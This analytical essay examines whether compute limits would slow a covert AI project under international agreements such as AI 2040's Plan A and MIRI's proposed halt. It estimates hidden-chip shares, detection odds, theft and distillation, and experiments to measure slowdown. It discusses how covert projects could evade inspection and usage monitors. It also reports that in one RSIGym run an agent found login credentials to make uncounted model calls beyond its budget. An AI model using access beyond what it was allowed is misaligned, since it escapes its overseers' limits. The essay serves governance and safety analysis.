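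For AI that matches top human experts, however, Greenblatt expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations of ability. At that rate, the same improvement of about 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute, or almost 400,000 H100s if the algorithm and the length of the run stayed the same. So modest hardware could be enough for human-level AI without being enough for superintelligence.

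### What would favour each side

Byrnes expects LLMs to remain research tools, comparable to programming software, and never to found and run a billion-dollar company on their own. His view would become more likely if LLMs stalled well short of running such a company despite much more compute. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, which counts against the prediction that LLMs will remain tools, although people still supervised that work.

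The success of LLMs would not rule out an algorithm that needs less compute, though. Automated researchers might even find one sooner than people would. A new learning algorithm would support Byrnes more directly if it improved much faster with compute than the Transformer in small experiments, and continued to do so in runs 100 or 1,000 times larger. A working model of the cortex that learned practical tasks from little data would also support him.

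Greenblatt's view would gain support if new architectures kept appearing first as expensive systems that were useful but flawed, and took years to become cheap. Hanson's view would also gain support if each new architecture needed a long series of further improvements from many different groups.

The clearest evidence for Byrnes's view would be a system that was trained on a few dozen chips and did valuable intellectual work that LLMs cannot do. He estimates that superintelligence would then be at most two years away, and possibly only days.

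## Covert projects: how much compute they could have and how long they would need

No inspection system can find every chip, so an agreement to limit AI can work only if takeoff on hidden chips would be slow. If takeoff were fast, an agreement that controlled 99% of the world's chips could still fail because of the other 1%.

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on this. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause training and let each other's inspectors into their data centres, then develop AI slowly under shared rules. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, told Axios that this should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026). The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Five of the scenario's authors give Plan A a 3 to 15%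 chance of happening, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

Even a successful agreement would last only a limited time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, notes that governments may abandon it, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms may also make it possible to build dangerous AI on university-scale hardware, or a hidden project may build it first. Alexander says the group calculates that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade".

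### How much hardware could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. One of the plan's authors puts the median at roughly 0.5%. He thinks a secret American project could probably obtain a similar share, though the group has studied that case less closely.

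In absolute terms, the median was about 1.5 million H100e when the scenario came out. But one branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with only about 500,000 H100e, when the world has about 200 million. In an online discussion, a co-author described such a project as having about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

Most of the differences disappear when each figure is compared with the right world total. According to Hamamoto, Plan A requires every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100e, to account for its hardware. That implies a world total of about 280 million H100e, 0.5% of which is 1.4 million, close to the median. The 200 million figure is for the start of 2029, before another year of chip production. The branch's 500,000 H100e is 0.25% of that, which is below the median but well inside the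 interval.

The median estimate of how much compute a project could divert also doesn't account for later detection. Large stockpiles are presumably easier to find than small ones, so the projects that stayed hidden would tend to have less than 1.5 million H100e.

The factor of 30 makes most sense as a comparison with one leading company. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute was about 5.4% of the world total. The same share of a world total of 280 million H100e is about 15 million, which is 30 times the compute of the project in the branch but only ten times the median of 1.5 million. For the median to be a thirtieth of the leading company's R&D compute, that company would need 45 million H100e for R&D, or 16% of the world total. The industry could become that concentrated by 2029, but 16% is three times OpenAI's share in 2025.

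The table applies the central slowdown exponent, 0.78, to both possibilities.

| Hidden compute (H100e) | Slowdown if the leader has 15 million | Slowdown if the leader has 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| 280,000 (low end, 0.1%) | 22 times | 53 times |
| 500,000 (scenario branch) | 14 | 33 |
| 1.5 million (median) | 6 | 14 |
| 3.9 million (high end, 1.4%) | 2.9 | 6.7 |

The figures above 14 extrapolate far beyond the original tenfold estimate, but the table shows that the amount of hidden hardware matters at least as much as the exponent. Across the group's interval for diverted compute, the slowdown relative to a leader with 15 million H100e ranges from about 3 to 22.

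Alexander's figures are less favourable to the agreement. He writes that the group expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden, slightly more than the high end of the interval. Hamamoto notes that the scenario itself is more optimistic. In the scenario, each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Inspectors cannot trace about 1% of compute from sales records, but they later find half of that in data centres identified from satellite images.

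A covert project with 1.5 million H100e would be small by the standards of 2029, but it would have more hardware than OpenAI used for all its R&D at the end of 2025. If it ran all its chips for three months at 40% of their rated speed, it could complete a training run of nearly 5 × 10^27 operations, dozens of times the size of the largest runs up to 2025.

### How one year of work could take more than ten

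A reader of *AI 2040* was baffled by the dates in the branch about the Chinese project, which seemed to put TED-AI at about 2043 and superintelligence at about 2044. In the version without an agreement, superintelligence arrives in 2031. Since Plan A takes full effect early in 2030, the covert project appears to need more than ten years to do what would take about a year without the agreement. The reader found this especially strange because Plan A makes nearly all AI research public, so the project could use other people's discoveries.

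The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives much of the progress and the covert project has very little of it. In the branch, the covert project has 500,000 H100e when the world has 200 million, about half of them for AI R&D. It therefore has a two-hundredth of the compute the whole industry was using for research, and perhaps a thirtieth of what one leading company was using. The AI Futures Project conceded that the answer also depends on how much algorithmic progress leaks to the covert project.

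As a rough check, extending the sixfold estimate to a thirtyfold cut in compute implies that one year of work would take 14 years, with a range of 6 to 22. Counting from 2030, the central figure gives 2044, the same year as in the branch.

The match between the two numbers is weak evidence, because the same group produced both and the calculation leaves out several things that would change the date. A leading company's one-year takeoff benefits from adding chips, which a covert project could not do. With Kokotajlo's parameters, stopping compute growth alone makes takeoff about three times as long. The calculation may also undercount the remaining work. One author says the agreement to pause training starts about a year before the automated coder milestone, which leaves closer to two years of work at the leader's pace. Both corrections would move the date well beyond 2044, while help from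 published research would make it earlier.

The larger estimates of hidden compute make the reader's objection harder to answer. Alexander's 1.5% is about 4.2 million H100e. If a leading company had 15 million for R&D, the hidden project would be only 2.7 times slower and could do two years of the company's work in about five and a half. If the company had 45 million, the project would need about 13 years. "North of a decade" therefore requires either that the leader have a very large amount of compute or that the lack of new chips slow the project substantially more.

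The reader also asked why the project would not start from the advanced AI that everyone else was using by then. Plan A allows companies to deploy AI at the level of top human experts from about 2035. One author answered that a covert project would find it very hard to use those systems for AI research without being detected, because monitors check what people use them for. The project would therefore have to build its own AI.

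On the reader's interpretation of the branch, the project takes 13 years to build TED-AI but only one more year to reach superintelligence. If the other parties discovered the project only after it had built expert-level AI, they would have a year or less to stop it before it reached superintelligence.

### Takeoff against detection

A long takeoff protects the agreement only if somebody finds the project before it finishes. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the project in each year it stays hidden, the chance that it is still hidden after t years is 0.8^t. The 20% is an illustrative assumption with no source behind it.

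The table uses the low, central and high takeoff times for a project with a thirtieth of the leader's compute and one year of work left.

| Yearly chance of detection | Still hidden after 6 years | After 14 years | After 22 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 49% | 32% |
| 10% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% | 4% | 1% |

If a project has a 20% chance of being detected each year and takeoff takes the central time, it has only a 4% chance of finishing in secret. The overall risk is higher because takeoff might be faster. If the fast, central and slow takeoff times have probabilities of 30, 40 and 30%, the average chance of success is about 10%, and about four fifths of that comes from the fast case, which takes six years. Evidence that ruled out a fast takeoff would therefore be much more useful to the parties than a more precise central estimate.

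The chance of detection probably varies between projects. Suppose half of all covert projects have a 40% chance of detection each year and the other half are so well hidden that inspectors can never find them with existing methods. The average chance in the first year is still 20%, but just over half of the projects remain hidden after six years and half after 14. A slow takeoff protects against the well-hidden projects only if the additional years bring new ways of looking for them.

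The AI Futures Project expects that inspectors would find a covert project of this size. In the scenario, better lie detectors and monitoring that can check how chips are used without revealing private data make each side very confident by 2040 that the other has no covert project. The group thinks inspectors would very probably find a project of this size even without such technology, though it is less sure.

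A hidden fleet would shrink if the project could not replace failed chips. If it lost 7% of its chips each year, about half would be gone after ten years. At the central exponent, further progress would then be about 1.7 times slower than with the original fleet. Detection does not stop a project by itself, so if the other parties need a year to respond, they have to find a six-year project within five years. The chance that they don't find it in time then rises from 26% to 33%.

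The group's best guess is that a covert project like the one in its estimates has about a 10% chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040. The closeness to the 10% average above is a coincidence, because the 20% detection rate was an assumption and the milestones differ.

Another author puts the risk from covert projects in the first ten years at around 20%. His figure covers a broader event, in which a project overtakes the permitted developers or comes close enough to force them to speed up, even if those developers know about the project. It also allows for the possibility that neither government tries, so he is more pessimistic than comparing 10% with 20% suggests. Both figures are well below the group's estimate of about a 50% chance that the agreement collapses or seriously weakens over a similar period.

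### Published research, stolen models and late starts

Under Plan A, companies publish their training code and algorithms so that outsiders can check whether new models are safe. Covert projects can read them too. One of the authors has estimated how much of the permitted developers' progress would leak under different rules, assuming that half of it comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute:

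| Rule | Share of total progress that covert projects could use |
|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all research | 38% |
| Selected auditors see the research and release only safety findings | 24% |
| Researchers and auditors work in isolation and release almost nothing | 7% |

The 38% consists of about two thirds of the progress in algorithms and data, plus a tenth of the progress from training compute, which a covert project could obtain only by stealing trained models. The group expects algorithms to leak only partially because some improvements, such as large collections of training tasks and software designed around particular chips, are hard to copy from a description.

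Suppose a covert project would need 14 years by itself, but such leaks supply a third of the software progress it needs. It would then have to make only two thirds of the discoveries itself, which would take a little over nine years. With a 20% chance of detection each year, its chance of finishing in secret would rise from 4% to 12%. The permitted developers would have to publish the right discoveries early enough for the project to save this much time, so 12% is closer to an upper limit for a leak of that size.

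In a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one critic of Plan A wanted governments to restrict AI research as they restrict military radar and nuclear weapons research, with security clearances and penalties for sharing results. Chinese and American officials would work in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that this would not keep discoveries from the two governments, which are also best able to run a large covert project. If researchers found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know it and either could use it secretly.

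The critic replied that it would still be better if only two governments had the algorithm, but that the outcome would probably be disastrous anyway. Secrecy hinders small groups more than it hinders the signatories. The AI Futures Project stressed in its own reply that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems and the arguments for their safety are sound.

A covert project that stole a permitted model could skip the work of building one. If it stole an expert-level model in 2035, it would have TED-AI about eight years earlier than in the scenario branch. If it then progressed as fast as in the branch, it would reach superintelligence a year after that.

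Preventing theft therefore matters more as the permitted models improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A limits the data centres' network connections so severely that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. The group does not expect these measures to be perfect, since it assumes 10% leakage for training progress.

A covert project could get part of the benefit of theft by distilling the permitted models, though research beyond the permitted level would still be slow. As the limit on permitted capabilities rises, covert projects therefore get a better starting point every year, unless developers and monitors can prevent large-scale copying.

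*A late start.* The agreement also provides much less time if it begins after AI has taken over AI research. One author says that covert projects would be "much more worrying" in that case. He thinks the prospects look very good if the agreement starts a year before the automated coder milestone, and better still if it starts earlier. The table shows why, again assuming a 20% yearly chance of detection.

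| Work left at the leader's pace | Time at a sixfold slowdown | Chance of staying hidden | Time at a 14-fold slowdown | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 years | 7% | 28 years | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 6 years | 26% | 14 years | 4% |
| 6 months | 3 years | 51% | 7 years | 21% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 89% | 14 months | 77% |

In the last row, even a 14-fold slowdown would barely give inspectors time to search. The covert project would need to have a copy of the latest model when the agreement began. A government could arrange this if it controlled a leading company, but an outside group would first have to build or steal one.

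A covert project also has to be slower than the permitted developers, who are still making progress under Plan A. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, another of the authors, has a median estimate of about six years for the permitted path from automated coder to AI capable of taking over the world, compared with about one year in an unrestricted race. A covert project that started at the same milestone and ran six times slower than the race would therefore arrive at about the same time as the permitted developers, and one that ran 14 times slower would still be far behind them.

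### Halting research as well as training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The agreement would stop dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe applications. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer.

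MIRI's upper limit is about a hundredth the size of the largest training runs up to 2025. A company with 2,800 H100s, the smallest holding that every company must account for under Plan A, could reach it in about ten days. Enforcing the limit would therefore require inspectors to find much smaller groups of chips than they would need to find under Plan A.

A covert project with 1.5 million H100e could perform 10^24 operations in about half an hour, so the training limit would not slow it once it had hidden the chips. The restrictions would affect it indirectly, because other developers would publish fewer discoveries and there would be no steadily improving models for it to steal or distil. It would have to make most of the remaining progress itself, at the pace its own hardware allowed.

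An early halt would also leave more work to do. If the halt began three years before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, a project slowed sixfold would need 18 years and one slowed 14-fold would need 42. These figures are somewhat too high, because a chip shortage slows progress less at that stage, but even a project slowed fivefold would need 15 years.

Governments would find a research ban harder to verify than a limit on large training runs, because a few researchers can develop an idea with little equipment and the results are easy to copy. The ban would also have to last. If it has a 50% chance of collapsing within ten years and the risk stays constant, it has a 75% chance of collapsing within 20. The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to an indefinite halt mainly because it expects a halt to be unstable over time, although it calls a halt a serious proposal that might turn out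 to be better.

A covert project could also gain more from a modest success under a halt than under Plan A. When one reader suggested that governments dismantle the whole supply chain for advanced chips, a member of the group replied with an imagined scenario set in 2040. In it, negotiations over how to restart AI development are still dragging on, while a covert project with 100,000 chips has improved its algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude and is a few years from automating AI research. That project might have the best AI in the world well before it reached superintelligence. Under Plan A, it would have little strategic advantage, because the rest of the world would already have expert-level AI by then.

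Another reader answered that superintelligence would be less immediately dangerous in a world without advanced chips or robots. Unless it could create powerful weapons with almost no industry, it would have to build factories that other countries could see and bomb. Under Plan A, much of that industry would already exist. Compared with Plan A, a halt therefore makes it easier for a covert project to get ahead, but harder for it to turn its lead into power quickly.

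### Permitted compute if the agreement collapses

Plan A lets the permitted developers build enormous numbers of chips because inspectors can watch a data centre and governments can shut it down, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Tom Davidson objects that this accumulates "dry tinder". Rules keep the additional chips away from research that would speed up an intelligence explosion, but their owners could quickly switch them to that research if the agreement collapsed.

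Hamamoto reports that the world has 60 billion H100e in the scenario's chapter for 2034, 300 times as many as at the start of 2029. If a tenfold cut in compute makes takeoff six times slower, a tenfold increase should make it about six times faster, so a one-year takeoff would last two months. Nobody can sensibly extend this estimate to a 300-fold increase, because other limits on research would matter more by then. But more compute would still make takeoff faster, so if Plan A collapsed, takeoff could be much faster than if the parties had never agreed to it.

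Building more chips also makes verification harder. A stockpile of 1.5 million H100e is about 0.5% of the world total in 2029, but 0.0025% of a world total of 60 billion. To rule out a covert project of that size, inspectors would then have to account for 99.9975% of the world's compute. If they could account for only 99.5%, up to 300 million H100e could be missing, which is more than the world total in 2029.

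The group answers Davidson by proposing to make the extra chips easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could seize them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would rather destroy its chips than let the other have them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves of compute, agreed in advance to preserve the earlier balance of power.

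If both countries acted as planned, this would remove most of the compute that could fuel an intelligence explosion. It would also make any hidden chips more important. A secret stockpile of 1.5 million H100e would hardly matter beside 60 billion, but it could be a significant advantage over a rival that had only its agreed reserve. A government that expected the agreement to fail would therefore have more reason to keep a secret stockpile.

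An alternative is to restrict the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue more freely. Someone who helped with the scenario told the AI Futures Project that heavy limits on compute could by themselves provide a delay of 15 to 30 years in many cases. There would also be much less hardware to redirect if the agreement collapsed. But one of the plan's authors objected that this version would let more algorithms reach covert projects while the agreement was in force.

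## Measurements that would narrow the estimates

A covert project with a thirtieth of a leading company's compute might need 6 to 22 years to do one year of the leader's work. The range is this wide because the slowdown exponent is uncertain. That exponent depends on λ (how much research slows when a project loses chips) and β (how quickly improvements get harder to find).

The AI Futures Project attributes most of its uncertainty to the current rate of software progress, which bears mainly on β. But in the simple takeoff formula, the slowdown from having less compute depends more on λ. With λ at 0.6, a tenfold cut in compute slows takeoff by a factor of 4.6 if β is 0.2 and 6.0 if β is 0.8. With β at 0.4, the same cut slows it by a factor of 3.7 if λ is 0.4 and 7.2 if λ is 0.8. The most useful measurements would therefore directly test how much research slows with fewer chips.

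If β is 0.4 and a tenfold cut in compute makes research about 4.9 times slower, takeoff slows sixfold. If research slowed by a factor of only 2.3, takeoff would slow by a factor of 3.5 and the exponent would be 0.54. If research slowed by a factor of 7.3, takeoff would slow by a factor of 8 and the exponent would be 0.90.

### Giving the same problem different budgets

A controlled experiment would give several teams the same research problem and starting code but different numbers of chips. If a team with ten chips reaches a result in one week and a team with one chip takes five weeks, the tenfold cut in chips makes research five times slower. Organisers would need to compare how long teams take to reach the same result, because a score 10% higher can represent a small discovery or a large one. According to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence*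 (2026), a valid study sets its budget levels in advance and keeps the tasks, model family, tools, data and scoring the same at every level.

The closest existing test is in *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI agents to improve an open language model by changing its training data, its training settings and the software around it. Each agent had $500 to spend on training and on running models, and the team repeated four of the runs with $1,000. With the larger budget, three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than three percentage points, and the fourth fell by six points. There was only one run per setting. No agent spent its whole budget, so the limits may not have affected the scores.

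A twofold difference in budget is also too small. With λ at 0.6, doubling a project's compute makes research only 1.5 times as fast, which is easy to miss when results vary from run to run. A tenfold difference would make it four times as fast.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures research taste, is the best existing set-up for a larger test. The AI model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same eight tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert on each task with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025.

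Better research taste shortens takeoff for both large and small projects but need not change the ratio between their takeoff times. The effect on dates could be large. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's parameters, the chance that better taste alone keeps accelerating research rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because their tasks are small and easy to score.

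Researchers could estimate λ by running the same tasks with one H100 and with ten. The existing runs show how much a researcher gains from more time on one chip, which allows more rounds of learning from results. Extra chips allow more experiments in each round. If ten chips for a day were as useful as one chip for ten days, a tenfold cut in chips would make research ten times slower. If most of the parallel experiments taught researchers little, the slowdown would be much smaller.

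An experiment of this size could rule out part of the published range. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared two ways of running the same model, with six attempts at each of the eight tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio extended by a factor of about 1.6 in each direction. With similar noise, a measured slowdown of 4.9 would have an interval of about 3.1 to 7.6. That would exclude the low end of the published range, 2.3, but the organisers would need more tasks to exclude the high end, 7.3.

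Agents make this affordable. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run by a human expert cost $9,123, including salary. At those prices, 48 runs would cost about $13,500 with agents and $440,000 with human experts.

### Why results from agents could mislead

Current agents waste a lot of compute. In *ComputeWise* (2026), eight leading models used only 52% of their chip time for work needed to reach the answer. If an agent responded to a compute cut by eliminating waste, it could lose almost half its chips without losing any useful experiments. The measured exponent would then be too low for a project that already used its chips well.

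Poor judgement could instead make the exponent look too high, because a tight budget may slow AI agents more than it would slow a good researcher. *MLS-Bench*, a set of machine-learning research tasks, normally gives agents three full-size training runs. In one test, *MLS-Bench* (2026) let them divide the compute for two of those runs among experiments of any size. They generally did worse, despite having more options.

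Agents may also run out of ideas before they run out of compute. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' gains levelled off after about nine hours, and they spent much of the remaining compute on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. Ten times as many chips might help them little, even on a problem where a better researcher could use the chips well.

METR (2026) found a similar pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimates that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each further 1% improvement. Agents beat this rate only on budgets of up to $3,000, and some never did. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final code. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had continuous access to more chips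 than they used efficiently.

Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. In *TasteVal*, 21% of GPT-5 runs improved their chosen solution after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1 runs. An experiment with today's agents could therefore underestimate how much a cut in compute would slow the automated researchers in an intelligence explosion. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the measured slowdown was rising.

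Measuring how compute affects results requires assigning budgets to agents rather than letting them choose how much to use. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of a fixed budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. But an agent may keep going because its search is going well. Many of the runs that used less compute also completed as many experiments as the others, using methods that needed less computation.

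Organisers would have to enforce the budgets too. In one *RSIGym* run, Claude Opus 5 found login credentials that let it call other models without spending its allowance. It made 15 successful requests before Meng and colleagues stopped the run and excluded it. The requests were worth only six cents, but more uncounted use would make a small budget look more productive than it was.

A second experiment could test how far thinking can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's company data left unresolved. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.0 think for much longer while its experiments ran. It then reached the same score with 1.38 times less experiment compute, but its total cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for the saving runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no saving. A large saving would favour a lower exponent for a project with plenty of human researchers. It would help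 a project less if the extra thinking had to run on the same scarce chips.

### Anthropic's research tests

Anthropic has published results from automated research, but not the comparison between budgets needed here. Each time it releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

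Those two results came from different models, so they don't measure the effect of compute. Anthropic could measure that effect on this task by giving one model the full number of chips and then a tenth of them. The effect might be small, because each test of the code involves training only a small system. A small effect here would not mean compute matters little when researchers need to train large models.

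Anthropic also asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. The comparison does not isolate the effect of compute, because the researchers and their working time also differed. Repeating the agents' experiment with $1,800 of compute would be a first step toward measuring that effect.

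The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Any small experiment could have the same problem, because it may find methods that work only in small models. To check this, organisers could let teams explore with different compute budgets and then train one large model with each team's best method. The AI Futures Project's research priorities include the closely related question of how much software progress would slow if governments restricted large experiments. If methods from teams with small compute budgets failed more often in the large model, the exponent would be higher than small-scale tests suggest.

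### How companies divide their compute

Company records could show how research works at the relevant scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open model family.

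The best split between research and training depends on r, so the records offer a rough check on r. If OpenAI's split, with 90% going to research, were the best one, r would be 9, far above the usual estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. With λ at 0.6, β would then be about 0.07, and a tenfold cut in compute would slow takeoff by a factor of only 4.2.

A more likely explanation is that the categories differ. In the growth law, training includes all computation that improves the best model. Epoch AI counts only the final run that produced each released version, so the other 90% probably includes work that is training under the growth law's definition. If better records showed a larger training share, β would be higher for a given λ, and so would the exponent.

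The split also depends on when companies release models. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI attributes partly to market pressure to release GPT-5 quickly. The 2024 figures are also out of date. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

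The public figures for Anthropic are less detailed. Epoch AI uses press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. These figures do not separate experiments from final training. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of any company's research spending goes to running AI researchers. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much a company's human staff would reduce the effect of a cut in compute.

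Companies of different sizes split their compute in similar ways, which gives some support to the assumption that a project would cut every use of compute in the same proportion. But a company that has always been small may organise its research differently from one that has just lost most of its chips. Records from before and after a sudden change in supply would be better evidence. SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so sizeable transfers happen. A company could compare how quickly its researchers improved training efficiency before and after such a transfer, though its staff and AI tools might also have changed.

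Comparing teams within a company would avoid some of these problems, but managers tend to give more chips to the projects they think will succeed. A company could instead assign part of its spare compute by lottery and record how long each team took to reach agreed goals. The exponent would be near the top of the published range if teams with a tenth of the chips took seven times as long, and near the bottom if they took twice as long.

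### Developers that already have fewer chips

Open-weight developers publish their trained models for anyone to download. Many of the leading ones are Chinese companies with less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so their progress might suggest what a small project can do. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the frontier, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In 2025, Epoch AI had said only that frontier capabilities were likely to become widely available in less than a year.

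In the time-horizon model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, a developer that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays the same distance behind, whatever the values of λ and β. So if a follower's compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's, a short lag doesn't show that compute matters little, and the exponent can't be estimated from the lag even if the follower is perfectly independent.

The lag reflects how much followers learn from leaders. If 90% of R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a follower who already knows the answers could repeat the final training runs with the other 10%. Epoch AI makes this point about the compute needed to catch up. Published methods and distillation supply many of the answers. A follower with a tenth of the compute could therefore stay close behind, even if independent research on that budget would be many times slower.

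A covert project trying to go beyond every public model would lose this advantage. The closest comparison would be a developer whose hardware had stopped growing and who could not use new methods or outputs from elsewhere. The exponent would be close to 1 if that developer's progress fell almost in proportion to its compute, and much lower if it kept improving at nearly its previous pace. No developer fits this description well. Researchers could at least check whether the lag grows when leaders keep a model and its methods secret, which would show how much of the catching up depends on copying. The AI Futures Project lists tighter bounds on the gains from distillation as another open problem.

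### Asking researchers what they would lose

Surveys are the quickest of these measurements, and the sixfold estimate already relies on a poll of AI researchers. A larger survey could ask people at several companies how long their recent projects would have taken with a tenth of the chips. A typical answer of about 2.3 times as long would support the low exponent, about 4.9 times the central one, and about 7.3 times the high one.

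The wording of the question can affect the estimate. Suppose a full-sized team makes its software 5.1 times as efficient in a year, and a team with a tenth of the chips needs four years to do the same. With β at 0.4, the smaller team's software would become about 1.7 times as efficient in the first year, which is 32% of the larger team's gain measured in orders of magnitude. Researchers asked how much they would achieve in a year with a tenth of the chips could correctly answer "about a third as much", and an analyst might then infer a threefold slowdown when the true slowdown was fourfold.

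People can also misjudge their own productivity. Anthropic expects that the true gain from AI was somewhat lower than the fourfold gain its staff reported. Few researchers at leading companies have recently worked with a tenth of their usual compute, so their guesses about the effects of such a cut could be even less accurate. They may also exaggerate the harm because they want more chips, or because they are thinking of their current projects rather than the ones they would choose after a year of scarcity.

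Interviewees who have moved between large companies and academic laboratories could answer from experience. Before organisers run a budget experiment, they could also ask researchers to predict its result. If the predictions were accurate, surveys could help extend the results to large training runs, which are too expensive to repeat many times.

The table ranks the possible measurements by how much each would narrow the slowdown exponent, assuming that someone carried it out well.

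| Rank | Measurement | What it would estimate | Evidence by October 2026 | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same research problem with a tenfold difference in chips, followed by a test in a large model | The direct slowdown of research, and so λ | Four pairs of agent runs with a twofold difference in budget | Whether the exponent is nearer 0.54 or 0.78, and with enough tasks whether it is as high as 0.90 |
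| 2 | Research pace in company teams before and after a change in compute | λ at the scale of leading companies | No public data | Whether results from small experiments apply to frontier research |
| 3 | Survey of researchers, checked against experiments | λ for work that is too expensive to test | Small polls about compute, and larger ones about the benefits of AI | A rough range, if the predictions prove accurate |
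| 4 | Division of R&D compute among experiments, AI researchers and training | The ratio of λ to β, and how much labour depends on chips | About 10% for final training at OpenAI in 2024, but no figures for AI researchers | Whether a project would cut all uses in proportion, but not λ itself |
| 5 | Lag of developers with less compute | How much followers gain from leaders | About four months overall, and four to seven on cyber tasks | Very little about independent progress, unless the developer cannot copy others and its hardware stays fixed |
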